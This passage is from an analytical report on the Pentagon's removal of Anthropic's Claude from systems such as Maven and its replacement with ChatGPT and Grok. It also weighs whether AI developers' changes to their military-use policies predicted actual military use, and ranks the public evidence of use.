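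The Pentagon was also adopting a new Anthropic model while it removed the old ones. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered first for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it around then. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute. The removal therefore took long partly because the department still wanted Anthropic's models and partly because Claude was hard to remove.

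### Did the Pentagon replace Claude in Maven?

Michael's claim that Maven had moved "months ago" conflicts with the BBC's reporting. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven and said people were still using it widely until shortly before the October announcement.

Both accounts could be partly right. Palantir might have made ChatGPT or Grok the main model in Maven while some workflows still used Claude, or the late use against Iran might have been in other classified systems, which were part of the remaining 10%. One account could also be wrong. Hegseth had promised a "seamless transition" in February, and Michael had an interest in reporting one. The BBC spoke to contractors and former national security officials, and some may have been describing an arrangement that had already changed.

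Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the delay as evidence that the models were deeply integrated. She told the BBC that such tools are not simply "plug and play" and can be hard to remove once they are part of a system.

### What a quick replacement implies

Seven months is quick for changing part of a wartime intelligence system. By Michael's account, the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven in less than the 203 days ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil, which is unclassified.

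This is possible because a language model is easier to separate from the surrounding software than most components are. Maven sends the model text and receives text back, so engineers can redirect requests to another company's model with fairly small code changes. Existing security approvals may have helped too, since OpenAI's models were already authorized for Secret data on Microsoft's cloud.

The instructions written for the model are harder to transfer to a replacement. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites a Reuters report that Maven uses multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. Given a prompt that makes Claude list possible launch sites in a fixed format, another model might add explanations, leave out doubtful cases or refuse. Engineers would have to check and adjust each workflow, and analysts would have to learn what kinds of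 mistakes the new model makes.

A quick replacement is therefore evidence against strong technical lock-in, but not against heavy use. Michael's description of a department "solely reliant" on Claude is compatible with his claim to have moved Maven off Claude within months if the department needed a capable model rather than features that only Claude had.

The replacement might also have been quick because the Pentagon tested the new models less thoroughly than it should have. Tech Times reported that it did test them, but Michael described the results in terms of what users preferred. He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than both. Neither comment is about accuracy, and in targeting work, a fast model that misidentifies more buildings would be worse than the one it replaced. Analysts under pressure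 might not notice the errors for some time.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude itself, but this did not remove Claude from everything it buys, and code that Claude helped write keeps running without the model. Steptoe's lawyers noted on 19 October that the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly to contractors. Lin also found that contractors supply the government with products they created, to varying degrees, with Anthropic's technology.

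## How well the policy changes predicted use

The policy changes predicted military use poorly. The two developers with no known reversal, xAI and Anthropic, got at least as far into military work as the three that loosened a restriction. The table gives the furthest stage supported by public evidence for each developer, though some may have gone further.

| Developer | Policy change | Stage before it | Stage by late 2026 | Delay |
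|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted its ban, 10 January 2024 | Availability, through Microsoft | Use on Maven, by a Pentagon official's account | 32 months |
| Meta | Made exceptions to a ban it kept, 4 November 2024 | Availability, by Scale AI's account | Availability in an Army chatbot service | 6 months |
| Google | Deleted its pledge, 4 February 2025 | Availability, through its cloud | Routine office use on GenAI.mil | 10 months |
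| xAI | None known | Not applicable | Use on Maven, by the same official's account | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | None; it made exceptions but kept two limits | Not applicable | Use in military operations, until the Pentagon removed Claude | Not applicable |

The delays are approximate. OpenAI's is measured to 10 September 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters including Vincent what Maven's users thought of ChatGPT. They had presumably been using it for some time. The other two are measured to the launches of GenAI.mil and the Army's service.

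xAI seems to have had no military ban to reverse. xAI's acceptable use policy of 2 January 2025, which took effect six months before the company signed with the Pentagon, does not mention the military or warfare. It does bar espionage, destroying property, developing weapons of mass destruction and "critically harming human life". The August 2026 version, issued under the name SpaceXSI, keeps those rules and adds no military ban. The January 2025 text replaced an earlier one, so xAI could have dropped a ban before then.

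A plain reading of xAI's rules would exclude most combat and much intelligence work. The company still agreed to put Grok on classified networks, so its public policy is a poor guide to the terms it gives the government.

### Use without a reversal

The table shows that all three companies' technology was available to military customers before the companies lifted their restrictions. Microsoft offered GPT-4 to the Defense Department under its own terms, and Scale AI was building Defense Llama months before Meta announced its exception. Google sold cloud services to the US and Israeli governments while its pledge was in force. Researchers linked to China's military adapted Llama without permission.

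The restrictions failed in different ways. A reseller can replace the developer's rules with its own, and nobody can reliably enforce rules on a model that anyone can download. Google could decide for itself what its pledge covered.

Outsiders also can't tell how often a ban stopped anyone. Stanford CRFM found that only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, so even a customer who lost access might not know which rule the developer had applied.

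It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a developer must permit military work before it can openly sell directly to the military. But it can give that permission privately, as Meta and Anthropic did through exceptions. OpenAI's October 2025 policy still barred "weapons development, procurement, or use", but four months later the company signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. On a plain reading of the public policy, a contracting officer could not ask ChatGPT to compare bids for artillery shells, even though buying shells is lawful.

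### Reversals that led to little visible use

OpenAI and Google both reached routine military use after their reversals. But two years after Meta's announcement, public evidence still shows little more than that Llama is available for military use. Meta should have been the fastest of the three, since it named 14 partners on the day of the announcement and one of them already had people using a military version of Llama.

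Some of that difference may not be real, because military use of a downloaded model is hard to detect. But Meta was also missing from the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with developers and from its May 2026 list of suppliers for classified networks. Those omissions are public, so undetected use of downloaded models can't explain them.

The timing also counts against the idea that the reversals led to deployment. The three policy changes were spread over almost 13 months, but the Pentagon signed its first prototype agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic within four weeks. xAI, which had no policy to reverse, signed on the same day as Google.

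The Pentagon's order that staff stop using Claude also contributed to the military's deeper use of OpenAI's tools in 2026. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline, cites BBC sources who said that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months, after the order. A former senior defense official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when the order came. Users had apparently not been waiting for OpenAI to change the policy that kept its models from them.

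The reversal still helped OpenAI, because a company with a published ban on military use would have been an awkward replacement for Anthropic. OpenAI had dropped its ban more than two years before the Pentagon needed a new supplier.

### Strict limits and deep use

Looser rules did not predict deeper use. Anthropic's rules were relatively strict, yet it dates its support for American forces from June 2024 and describes itself as the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024 but said that April that it had sold the Pentagon nothing. xAI signed its first Pentagon agreement in mid-2025.

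However, Anthropic's published policy makes the contrast look sharper than it was, because the company's terms with the Pentagon were looser than that policy. A fair comparison would use the terms each company gave the military, but most of those are secret.

A customer needs rules that allow the tasks it wants to do, but further freedom probably adds little until it wants to do something else. Anthropic's two limits allowed most of what the military was doing, and the company lost its place as a supplier only when the Pentagon demanded that every supplier accept all lawful uses.

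Michael has since described the limits more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The negotiations had ended over two other limits. He may have meant the ordinary commercial terms, since he also complained that companies supporting the department could not use Claude for what they needed. A ban on battlefield management is very unlikely to have applied to the Pentagon's own use, because the Pentagon had used Claude in Maven, which is close to a battlefield management system.

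### The limits of five cases

Five developers are too few to measure how informative a reversal is. If OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic count as deep cases and Meta as the only shallow one, then two of the four deep cases reversed a restriction (50%), and so did the one shallow case (100%). The likelihood ratio would be 0.5, so a reversal would lower a 30% estimate of deep use to about 18%.

That figure is not credible. If the military turned out to use Llama heavily on a classified network, no shallow case would remain and the ratio could not be calculated. A single counterexample among the five cases is enough to refute a claim that reversals are always necessary or always sufficient for use, but the cases can't show how much a reversal raises the chance of use.

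The cases also aren't independent. All five companies are American and have the same main military customer, and each could see what the others did. When Google deleted its pledge, OpenAI and Meta had already taken most of the public criticism for working with the military. In 2026 the customer pushed the companies toward the same terms. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements with other suppliers would make Anthropic drop its objections.

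The sample also leaves out failed deals. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had begun talks with any other AI company and failed to reach an agreement. A developer that loosened its policy and then got no deal would be the most useful comparison, but it would have had little reason to publicize the failure.

### Rival explanations for the reversals

The timing of all three changes is consistent with competition for government business. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue national security work. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes Google's change to a wish to stay competitive in the global AI race and criticizes the company for abandoning a prudent commitment without acknowledging the risks.

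The known contracts are too small to be the whole motive for the policy changes. The Pentagon initially committed about $2 million to each developer, and investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion in November 2026 while the Pentagon was excluding it. But a developer the Pentagon rejects can also lose other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Those potential losses are a much larger commercial reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, although the companies that changed their policies in 2024 could not have known the government would go so far.

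AFP noted that Google deleted its pledge two weeks after President Trump's inauguration. The change of administration can explain the timing of only Google's reversal, because OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump took office and Meta announced its exception the day before the election. The administration's influence is clearer in the 2026 contracts, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the "any lawful use" provision.

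OpenAI said its deletion was meant to make its rules clearer. No independent analyst cited here defends that explanation, and Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who reviewed the change in 2024, saw a real shift from safety toward legality. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights rejects the same defense for Google. It argues that Google's change may look cosmetic but replaced a clear commitment on human rights with an "almost meaningless" reference to them, and the old and new texts support that argument.

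Staff resistance may have weakened because employees became more willing to do military work or because they became less able to prevent it. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven, argues that they became less able to prevent it, and a court filing supports her. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities, and both companies went on supplying the Pentagon. Weaker staff resistance made the reversals easier, but it doesn't explain why executives wanted them.

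Meta and Google both cited rivalry with China when they announced their policy changes. Meyer accepted that this mattered to Meta but thought the company was mainly defending open models. He counted 13 uses of "open source" in the body of Nick Clegg's post announcing the change. He also cited a precedent in US export rules, which can restrict open-source encryption software unless its developers make it publicly available without limits on further distribution. Meta would not want similar rules for AI, and Meyer doubted that Washington would see fully open models as in the national interest. On this reading, military partners helped Meta present Llama as an American asset just as some in Congress were calling for export controls.

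Competition is the best general explanation for the reversals, though the fight over open models was probably as important in Meta's case. Under all five explanations, a company with no military users would have had the same reasons to change its policy. A reversal therefore does little to distinguish deep military use from shallow use.

### Better indicators, ranked

Six other kinds of public evidence vary in how well they predict military use. The ranking below runs from most to least informative, based on how they performed in these cases.

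Litigation produced the only official confirmation that the military used a named developer's model in operations. A court would be very unlikely to describe such use if it had not happened. But court records exist only where someone sues, the parties choose what to tell the judge, and a fact can go unchallenged because neither side cares about it. For example, Lin's order repeats, as undisputed, a statement from Anthropic's side that it "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance, outside the negotiations over its limits. This is weaker evidence than a survey of users would be.

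The Pentagon's removal of Claude appears to have slowed over time. On 15 June 2026, 108 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Over the next 87 days, the share rose to about 90%. If both figures measure the same thing, the pace fell from at least 0.6 percentage points a day to less than 0.3, as one would expect if teams left the hardest work until last.

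The time it takes to remove a tool can be a misleading sign of how heavily it was used. A slow bureaucracy may take months to remove a tool that few people use, especially if the order allows six months. A quick replacement, which Michael claimed for Maven, doesn't rule out heavy use.

Counts of people who return every week, broken down by unit and task, would belong at the top of this ranking. The Pentagon has instead mostly published running totals for GenAI.mil, which include people who tried the portal once or used it because a manager told them to. Even accurate counts of weekly users would mostly cover office work.

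A report that a model runs in Maven is useful because Maven's purpose is known. But the program's name doesn't identify the model in use. Maven kept its name when, by Michael's account, ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude, and it used several models at once, according to the BBC's sources, as reported by TVN24. A contractor can also advertise a program's possible uses as if they were actual ones, as Scale AI's bomb-selection example showed.

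A model generally needs authorization before a unit can use it on a classified network, but many authorized products may go unused. If Michael was right that the Pentagon relied on Claude alone before the dispute, OpenAI's models had seen little use at the Secret level, even though Microsoft had held authorization for them for months. Authorization records can also miss models that are in use, because a contractor's authorization may cover a model without naming its developer.

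The Pentagon obligated the same sum to all four developers at award, so that funding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change any estimate of use. Spending should otherwise be a strong signal, since an agency could have spent the money on something else. Later payments might be more informative, but resellers, near-free prices and gaps in the public data obscure them.

### Two opposite errors in public evidence

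Announcements tend to overstate military use of AI, while secrecy hides it. These errors don't cancel out because they affect different stages of deployment. Companies and officials advertise the early stages, which are permissions, contracts and access. They are least willing to discuss the most advanced stage, use in military operations.

The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement of the classified agreements shows the first error. Warren observed that the release's only evidence of success was how much employees used AI, and those figures came from the unclassified portal. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that 1.3 million people were using AI for classified work.

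An announcement can also overstate how completely use has ended. In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had ceased using Anthropic's products. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer: "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain work or anything Anthropic refuses to do. He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer is also consistent with the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in cyber defense, which he had described in May as a separate national security matter (Freedom Bunker).

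Secrecy led people to underestimate the labs' military work. AFRICOM's purchase became public only because The Intercept obtained an internal document, and OpenAI's training contract with Cyber Command went almost unnoticed for months. A lawsuit forced the release of the 2025 prototype agreements. After reading them, Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the labs were "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood.

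Announcements are therefore weaker evidence of military use than they appear, and silence about operations should hardly lower an estimate of that use. A reader who is equally skeptical of both will overestimate military use of a company's models if it issues press releases and underestimate it if the company works through a contractor.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison between developers. Military use of Claude is the best documented partly because Anthropic sued. Google and xAI have had no such dispute, so equally deep use of Gemini or Grok in 2026 could have gone unreported. Michael's remark about relying on one model is good evidence that the military used Claude more deeply than other models before the ban, but it doesn't show which company's model it has used most deeply since.
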